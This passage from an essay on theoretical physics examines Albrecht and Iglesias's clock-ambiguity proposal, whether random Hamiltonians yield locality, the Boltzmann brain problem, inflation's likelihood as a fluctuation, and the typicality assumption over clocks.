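| 3/4 | 10⁻¹¹·⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10²²·⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴² | 10³ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴² | 10¹¹ | 10⁵³ | 10¹⁰⁶ |

The tables in both of their papers mistakenly give the mismatch as ΔE/T instead of (ΔE/T)². This doesn't affect the conclusion, since a number and its square are always on the same side of 1. The match is excellent for α = 1/2 and fails completely for the other two values.

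Even the success is less impressive than it looks. For α = 1/2, the window is at most a hundred-millionth of the temperature, and neither density changes appreciably across it. Almost any smooth spectrum with enough levels looks flat over so small a range, whether or not it is related to local fields.

### Which exponent is right

In three spatial dimensions, ordinary thermodynamics gives α = 3/4, because the entropy of radiation in a fixed box grows as E^(3/4). Albrecht and Iglesias use the one-dimensional value, α = 1/2, in three dimensions too, citing a conjecture by the physicist Erik Verlinde that extends the one-dimensional entropy formula to higher dimensions. In Verlinde's version, the entropy is proportional to √(E_C(2E − E_C)), where E_C is the Casimir energy, a part of the energy that does not grow in proportion to the size of the system. The entropy would grow as √E if E_C were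 constant, but for hot radiation in three dimensions E_C grows as √E. The entropy therefore grows as √(E^(1/2) × E) = E^(3/4), so the conjecture gives α = 3/4 rather than 1/2.

The temperatures support the same conclusion. For α = 3/4 the table gives about 40 kelvin, roughly the temperature the observable universe would have if all its energy were radiation. For α = 1/2, the wrong exponent, it gives 10³² kelvin, and the match works only because of this absurdly high temperature.

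Albrecht and Iglesias saw a possible prediction in the failure at 3/4. ΔE/T is only about 60 with the smaller box and the narrower window, and their estimates are rough, so they suggest that three may be the largest number of space dimensions compatible with a random Hamiltonian. But a field in two dimensions has α = 2/3, which makes ΔE/T 10⁴ or more with a box the size of the universe, so on those figures the limit would be one dimension.

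They also tried changing the distribution of the random matrices. Adding a cubic term can make the edges of the dome curve upwards, as the field theory's density does, but according to their formula this reduces the mismatch only by a factor of three. A sufficiently distorted distribution would match perfectly, but they reject that option because picking a distribution to fit the known laws would defeat the purpose of predicting them.

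The disagreement at second order can be seen in the heat capacity. Near the edge of the dome, T is twice the distance from the edge, so the heat capacity dE/dT is 1/2 in units of Boltzmann's constant, less than that of a single atom in a gas. Albrecht and Iglesias give 9/8 instead, but the difference is negligible compared with their estimate of 2 × 10⁸⁸ for the radiation in the universe. They had hoped that the negative heat capacity of black holes and other strongly gravitating systems would explain why the dome bends the wrong way, but they found no simple enough relation between that heat capacity and the dome's curvature.

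### From energies to neighbours

A Hamiltonian has a local description exactly when some local Hamiltonian has the same complete list of energies, so matching only a stretch of the spectrum does not establish locality. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, used this condition to show that almost no random Hamiltonian has a local description. For example, a ten-qubit Hamiltonian with only single-qubit terms and interactions between pairs has 436 adjustable coefficients but 1,024 energies. The spectra such Hamiltonians can produce therefore form a set of at most 436 dimensions in a space of 1,024, and a random spectrum has zero probability of landing on it. The gap between the number of coefficients and the number of energies widens rapidly as qubits are added.

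Cotler and colleagues also asked whether a Hamiltonian that is local in one split could be local in another. The Ising chain, a row of magnets that interact with their neighbours, is one example, because it is also a local chain in a second set of variables, each built from many of the original magnets. They proved that such cases are exceptional within a class of local Hamiltonians if at least one member has no second local description, and they found such a member numerically among translation-invariant chains of ten spins. So the energies of a local system probably determine which of its parts are neighbours. This would give the search for space a definite answer, but only for Hamiltonians that are local to begin with.

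Albrecht and Iglesias need only approximate locality. Cotler and colleagues suspected that this was rare too, but left the question open. Loizeau, Morone and Sels (2023), in *Unveiling Order from Chaos by approximate 2-localization of random matrices*, found otherwise for pairwise interactions. At each size, they generated 200 random matrices and searched for the pairwise Hamiltonian with the closest energies to each. Up to six qubits, the fit was exact to the precision of the computer. From there to 14 qubits, the most they could handle, the mean squared error fell faster than the number of dimensions grew.

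This is the best evidence so far that a random Hamiltonian can be simpler than it looks. But any pair of qubits in these fits can interact, so the models don't yet include space. An Ising model in which no spin ever flips also fitted with an exponentially falling error, though its couplings had to be tuned much more finely. Models can therefore closely match the same energies even when their parts behave very differently.

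Locality in space affects the spectrum differently. As a system whose parts interact only with their neighbours grows, its density of states approaches a Gaussian, as Loizeau and Sels (2024) explain in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) This happens because the total energy is close to a sum of many independent contributions, and such sums tend to a Gaussian. A random matrix has a semicircular density of states instead, so the random Hamiltonian as a whole is not equivalent to that of a large local system, though the two spectra could still match over a short stretch.

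### Subsystems without space

The proposal also assumes that quasi-separability leads to locality, and later work makes this doubtful. Loizeau and Sels divided random Hamiltonians into two halves that interact as little as possible. For ten qubits, entanglement between the halves grew about 100 times more slowly than with an arbitrary division, and the error in treating them as independent fell exponentially with system size. Two large halves are very different from a world of people, buses and planets, but because the procedure doesn't use distance, the result shows that weakly interacting parts don't require space.

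Locality does not guarantee quasi-separability either. Cotler and colleagues agree that an observer in a nonlocal split would soon spread out and lose its identity, but add that strong, chaotic interactions between neighbours could have much the same effect.

Albrecht returned to the problem with Adil, Rudolph and colleagues in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (2024). They looked for splits between a small system and its environment that have pointer states, which are states of the system that do not become entangled with the environment and so behave predictably. Their algorithm varied both the split and the initial state for four kinds of Hamiltonian, one of them random, and found suitable splits for every kind. The main runs used one qubit with an environment of two, and the largest used six qubits in all.

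A simple way to get pointer states for any Hamiltonian is to choose the split between system and environment so that every state of definite energy is a system state paired with an environment state. These pointer states last forever, but they never change, so a system in one of them could not learn anything. Some of the other solutions do change, but they have other drawbacks, such as protecting only one state or working only while the environment is in a special condition.

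The same Hamiltonian can have several of these splits, and the interactions in them need not be weak or local. Adil and colleagues note the parallel with the clock ambiguity. They know of no physically meaningful way to weight the competing splits, and say that assuming locality is not very different from assuming a particular split. This is a considerable retreat from the original proposal, in which the needs of observers were supposed to select locality.

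Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio have constructed a preferred split from the Hamiltonian and the state. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, objects that they put in the selecting quantities by hand, and that the same method could "derive" the masses of the elementary particles. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) extends the programme from space to causal order, on the grounds that starting from a Hamiltonian already assumes a notion of time. The search for fields in a random Hamiltonian also assumes one, since it starts only after someone has picked a clock.

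## Boltzmann brains, fine-tuning and the typical observer

To predict local laws, Albrecht and Iglesias need a rule for which of the many clocks and histories we should expect to find ourselves in. They use the typicality assumption, under which we reason as if we were "randomly selected" from all the observers in superspace, so we should expect laws under which observers do well. The prediction depends on this assumption, but they state it in a parenthesis and don't defend it. Albrecht had already spent years on a similar problem in cosmology, and that work tests the assumption much more severely.

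### Conditions and predictions

The policy of conditioning on general features of observation, rather than on guesses about life, goes back to Albrecht's 1994 rule that we should condition on as few observations as possible and predict as many of the others as possible. His example is a ferromagnet that cools slowly with no magnetic field around it. Nobody can predict which way it will end up magnetized. But if the spins in one corner point up, the spins everywhere else very probably do too, so observing one corner lets us predict the rest. Albrecht considered a question metaphysical if it remained open after we had used every observation.

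Albrecht (2003) defended the rule on grounds of economy in *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time*. Every known theory needs some data as input, such as masses and charges, and a theory that needs less will replace one that needs more. On this view, many anthropic arguments are flawed because they use as input data they should have tried to predict.

The rule doesn't imply that we are typical observers. In the magnet example, ordinary physics makes all directions equally likely, however many people look. Suppose a theory gives equal chances to a universe with one observer and a universe with a million, all of whom have the same data. Conditioning on the existence of such an observer leaves the odds even. Treating ourselves as a random draw from all these possible observers makes the larger universe a million times more likely, but that assumption needs a separate argument.

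### Other ensembles of laws

String theory seems to have an enormous number of stable vacuum states, known as the landscape, each with its own particles and forces. One underlying theory governs them all, and regions of space can tunnel from one vacuum to another, so in principle physicists could use the theory to calculate how often each occurs. But eternal inflation produces infinitely many regions of each kind. Albrecht (2009), in *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology*, complains that there is no agreed way to compare the infinities. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a much larger ensemble, in which every mathematical structure exists, whether or not it obeys quantum theory.

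The ensemble of clocks is narrower than Tegmark's because all its members obey quantum theory in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. This avoids the infinities. But no physical process leads from one clock to another, so nothing generates frequencies as tunnelling might in the landscape. The members are also alternative descriptions of one state rather than separate places, so it is unclear why anyone should add up the observers in all of them.

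In 1994, Albrecht tried to get a prediction from an ensemble of laws. Inflation is a hypothetical burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, driven by a field called the inflaton. The inflaton's potential, which is its energy at each value of the field, determines how long the burst lasts and the size of the resulting density ripples. Albrecht hoped that potentials with vanishingly small ripples would dominate the ensemble, perhaps because they produce the most volume. The details of the potential would then not matter, and inflation would simply predict a perfectly smooth and flat universe. Topological defects, flaws left behind as the universe cooled, would have seeded the galaxies. Albrecht saw that the simplest potentials leave no matter in the limit of vanishing ripples, so he added the condition that some must remain.

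Observations of the cosmic microwave background counted against this hope. Inflation's ripples all begin to oscillate in step, which produces a regular series of peaks when we plot the strength of the temperature variations against their angular size. Defects keep disturbing matter at different times, which blurs the peaks. By 2003, Albrecht was presenting the measured oscillations as support for inflation's own ripples. In *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology* (2014), he calls inflation's account of cosmic structure "extraordinarily successful". The failure doesn't refute the general approach, because the 1994 proposal was a guess about which potentials would dominate, and it could hardly have been more than that without a probability measure over them.

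### The Boltzmann brain problem

Imagine a box of gas that sits undisturbed for ever. Nearly all its microscopic arrangements look like evenly spread gas, so the box is almost always in equilibrium, with no arrow of time. If it spends equal time in every arrangement, then, because entropy is the logarithm of their number, the fraction of time it spends in a fluctuation with entropy S_F is

P = exp(S_F − S_max)

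where S_max is the entropy of equilibrium. Large drops in entropy are therefore fantastically rare, but in an eternity they all happen. Ludwig Boltzmann wondered whether the world around us could be one of them.

The observed universe is much larger than a fluctuation needs to be to produce an observer. A fluctuation that produces one room for one hour requires a far smaller drop in entropy than one that produces the room together with a city, a planet and billions of galaxies. Nearly every such room in the eternal history is therefore surrounded by chaos and dissolves when the hour is up. The smallest fluctuation that fits everything you seem to remember is a lone brain with false memories, which falls apart at once. A typical observer would be one of these Boltzmann brains.

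Albrecht illustrates this with a made-up system that cycles through 95 states. Each state has a level, where level 1 is equilibrium and higher levels have lower entropy. Each cycle contains one large fluctuation, which climbs to level 6 and back, and four small ones that reach only level 3. The system is at level 3 six times per cycle, and four of those times are during small fluctuations.

A Boltzmann brain with random memories would have no reason to trust the physics used in this argument, so the argument doesn't show that we are Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists generally use it instead to test theories, and reject a theory if it makes most observers Boltzmann brains. Stoica's argument from records applies much the same test to histories in which observers' memories don't match their surroundings.

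The usual way to pass this test is to assume that the universe began with very low entropy, which is known as the past hypothesis. Albrecht wanted to explain that beginning rather than assume it.

### Why inflation might be the cheaper fluctuation

Inflation alone doesn't explain the arrow of time. It produces the smooth, flat start of the big bang, but only if the inflaton begins in a nearly uniform state, which is itself very special. Albrecht admits that inflation only "passes the arrow of time buck" to the inflaton. He argues that it still helps, because a tiny fluctuation of the inflaton grows into an enormous region full of galaxies, and almost nothing else is needed to produce the large universe that Boltzmann's picture could not account for.

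In *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), Albrecht and Sorbo tried to quantify this. They assume a permanent cosmological constant, which makes the universe expand ever faster until it is empty. The result is de Sitter space, in which a horizon surrounds every observer and gives off very faint thermal radiation. The horizon has an entropy S_Λ of about 10¹²⁰. No other state has more entropy, so de Sitter space is the equilibrium.

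They were responding to a calculation by Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind that strongly disfavored inflation. The calculation treats whatever lies inside the horizon as the entire universe. The horizon during inflation is tiny, with an entropy of about 10¹⁰, while an early big bang without inflation has an entropy of about 10⁸⁵. The formula above then makes inflation less likely by a factor of exp(10¹⁰ − 10⁸⁵). The ordinary big bang is also unlikely compared with versions that have more entropy, such as one with a warmer microwave background today.

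Albrecht and Sorbo object that a small inflating region should leave the rest of the universe in equilibrium. They compare two fluctuations in a box of radiation. In one, the radiation from a cubic centimetre squeezes into a cubic millimetre, and in the other, twice as much radiation does. The second leaves more entropy in the cubic millimetre, but it is rarer by a factor of about exp(5 × 10⁸). A fluctuation's probability depends on the entropy of the whole box, and the second takes more of the box out of equilibrium.

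In de Sitter space, a lump of matter shrinks the horizon, which lowers the total entropy by about √(S_Λ S_S), where S_S is the entropy of a black hole with the lump's mass. The lump must then tunnel into an inflating state, with probability exp(−S_I), where S_I is the entropy of the inflationary horizon. Together these give

P_I ≈ exp(−√(S_Λ S_S) − S_I)

The 2004 paper has the wrong sign in front of S_I, but the term is too small to matter. If the lump has S_S = 10⁵, one of the paper's values, a fluctuation that starts inflation lowers the entropy by about 10⁶²·⁵ units. A fluctuation straight to the big bang lowers it by about 10¹⁰²·⁵, so inflation is overwhelmingly more likely.

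The two calculations differ on whether the space outside an inflating region has its own degrees of freedom, which is a question for quantum gravity. The tunnelling process is also in dispute. One analysis found that a similar process violates unitarity, the rule that probabilities keep adding up to one. Albrecht replies that the method used may not apply here. If this kind of tunnelling is impossible, a slower kind takes its place and restores the result against inflation.

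### Brains against seeds

The same formula applies to brains. Because a black hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass, the cost of a lump is proportional to its mass, so inflation beats a Boltzmann brain if its seed is lighter than the brain. In 2009, Albrecht estimated the seed's mass as

1.3 grams × (10¹⁶ GeV / E)²

where E is the energy scale of inflation. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and he concludes that the condition is "very easily met". *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem* (2016) arrives at a similar condition: ordinary brains outnumber fluctuated ones if a fluctuated brain takes more energy than restarting inflation.

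The condition fails if E is below about 3 × 10¹⁴ GeV, because the seed is then heavier than a human brain, and observations don't exclude such values. Albrecht and Iglesias also count automatic data recorders as observers, and a memory card can weigh less than half a gram, which is lighter than the seed even at 10¹⁶ GeV. A difference of one gram changes the probability by a factor of more than exp(10⁶⁰), and the number of observers in an inflated universe is far too small to compensate. Albrecht could exclude memory cards, but he would then need to define an observer, which he and Iglesias had hoped to avoid.

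### What counts as fine-tuning

Albrecht's 2009 paper develops this into a complete cosmology, de Sitter equilibrium, in which the universe fluctuates around de Sitter space forever. It has no initial conditions to tune, because the Hamiltonian determines the probability of every fluctuation. The arrow of time is one of the conditions assumed when making predictions, so its rarity doesn't count against the theory. Without that condition, the most likely universe would be empty. A universe counts as fine-tuned only if it is much less likely than other fluctuations that meet the same conditions.

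*Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* makes the more general point that deriving a true arrow of time from fluctuations around equilibrium seems very difficult. Entropy rises in both directions in time from the lowest point of an ordinary fluctuation, so the fluctuation has two opposite arrows.

Counting arrangements of particles also raises a problem, because it makes a universe that went through inflation look more finely tuned than one that did not. If the history of an inflationary universe ran backwards, its hot radiation would have to turn back into a nearly uniform inflaton field, and hardly any arrangement of particles would do this.

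Albrecht answered in 2014 that particles and fields may be the wrong things to count. He made up a second system of 95 states, in which the old microscopic states only roughly describe deeper ones. The system spends equal time in each deeper state, but these are arranged so that each cycle contains three large fluctuations and one small one. Six of the seven visits to level 3 therefore belong to large fluctuations. The particles' behavior looks fine-tuned even though nothing is fine-tuned at the deeper level.

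The example shows that equilibrium doesn't have to produce mostly Boltzmann brains, but not that any physical system behaves this way. Albrecht tried to imagine one made from boxes of gas, membranes and paddle wheels, but failed, and he knows of no fundamental theory with the right structure. He concedes that the idea may seem to exchange one exotic feature for another. The relation between the two levels now needs explaining instead of the initial state.

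Albrecht (2011), in *Cosmic curvature from de Sitter equilibrium cosmology*, calculates that de Sitter equilibrium generically leads to a measurable curvature of space today, so observations could support or falsify the model.

### If the clock fails

All this counting assumes that time runs for ever. Albrecht and Iglesias point out that a clock may work well throughout the observed history and fail outside it. "Eternity" would then be undefined, and so would the number of fluctuations in it. *Holographic Theories of Inflation and Fluctuations* (2011) makes a similar argument without clocks. It finds the case for Boltzmann brains compelling only in a finite system whose Hamiltonian never changes. Otherwise, a theorist can choose a Hamiltonian that changes in the far future so that no brains form, without affecting anything anyone could observe.

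Whether the clock fails before Boltzmann brains appear depends on N, the number of dimensions of the rest of the universe. The counting argument guarantees constant laws for only N/2 ticks. In 2009, Albrecht put the lower limit on N at around exp(10⁶⁰), or even exp(10¹⁰⁰). By his formula, a human brain fluctuates into existence about once in exp(10⁶⁹) years, and at this scale it makes no difference whether we count in years or ticks. If N is exp(10⁶⁰), the guarantee ends long before the first brain is expected, but if N is exp(10¹⁰⁰), there is time for an enormous number of them. The comparison is rough because the formula for brains assumes exp(10¹²⁰) states.

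Albrecht noticed this conflict between his two projects. De Sitter equilibrium needs laws that stay stable for at least one recurrence time, which requires about exp(10¹²⁰) states. He suggests that a universe in equilibrium might not need very stable laws, since almost nothing happens in it. But de Sitter equilibrium was attractive because a fixed Hamiltonian determines the probabilities of all fluctuations, which is hard to maintain if the Hamiltonian drifts.

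If a clock fails early enough, this removes the count of Boltzmann brains from only one history. Under other clocks, the same state contains histories with nothing but short-lived brains. If we are random observers from all of superspace, we have to count those brains too. The Boltzmann brain problem then becomes a question of how likely each clock is.

### A probability for every clock

Albrecht and Iglesias write that a physicist interpreting |ψ⟩ from scratch is "equally likely" to try any clock. They don't derive this, but it has a precise meaning in a finite superspace, where the Haar measure is the only probability distribution that weights all the rotations M equally.

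A random rotation has two unwelcome consequences. It turns every |ψ⟩ into a completely random vector, so the probabilities of the histories don't depend on the state of the universe. It also makes the rows of the resulting table independent, so what happens at one tick doesn't affect what happens at the next. The chance that the second row has at least a 99 per cent overlap with the one a given Hamiltonian would produce from the first is 0.01^(N−1), which is practically zero for such a large N. With the observables fixed in advance, observers who last for one tick vastly outnumber those who last for two, which is a far worse version of the Boltzmann brain problem.

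Albrecht and Iglesias avoid this by fitting the Hamiltonian and the observables to the table afterwards. But the number of observers in a history then depends on which observables we choose, so a measure over clocks is no longer enough to determine which observers are typical.

A different measure might favour orderly clocks, but it would need justification. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every probability physicists have used successfully comes from quantum mechanics. They estimate that quantum uncertainty determines which particle hits which after about eight collisions for billiard balls and less than one for water molecules. A coin toss depends on the timing of nerve signals, which varies by about a millisecond because of molecular motion in water. This is enough to change the toss by half a turn, so its 50–50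 odds may be quantum probabilities too. These estimates make it plausible that quantum noise can account for everyday chance, but they don't show that no other kind of probability could be justified.

Albrecht and Phillips then turn to a problem raised by Don Page. Suppose the universe contains two identical copies of an observer, A and B, who are about to make the same measurement. Quantum theory gives the probability of each result for A and for B, but not for an observer who doesn't know which copy they are. To get that probability, someone has to assume the chances of being A or B. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that counting observers doesn't produce probabilities, so Boltzmann brains elsewhere aren't a problem, however many there are, provided there is at least one realistic region. The problem remains if a single region can branch into either brains or a realistic cosmology, because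 quantum theory does assign probabilities to its branches. De Sitter equilibrium describes a single region of this kind, so the relative probability of brains and seeds still matters there.

Albrecht and Phillips's standard for probabilities undermines the typicality assumption, though they don't discuss clocks. The state |ψ⟩ gives probabilities only once we have chosen a clock, and it gives none for the clock itself. A physicist trying clocks at random wouldn't supply them, because those trials would be events in a history, which already requires a clock. Albrecht and Phillips allow probabilities without a quantum origin as priors, or personal starting points, but they want predictions that hardly depend on them. In the clock ambiguity, nearly everything depends on the prior, because a prior over clocks is in effect a prior over laws.

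The same gap appears in more recent work unrelated to clocks. Albrecht, Baunach and Arrasmith (2021), in *Einselection, Equilibrium and Cosmology*, simulated an oscillator with 30 states coupled to an environment with 600, and let the whole system reach equilibrium. They calculated the probability that the oscillator, given its state at one time, would later be in the state its own laws predict. This probability stayed close to one for a while, longest for coherent states, which resemble a classical swinging pendulum. So an equilibrium state can contain classical-looking histories with an arrow of time. But it also contains other sets of histories, and the formalism they use assigns probabilities within each set, not between sets.

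If we name the observables, as Stoica does, we need no measure over clocks. But then we can no longer use typicality to predict the laws, because we already assumed them when we named the observables.
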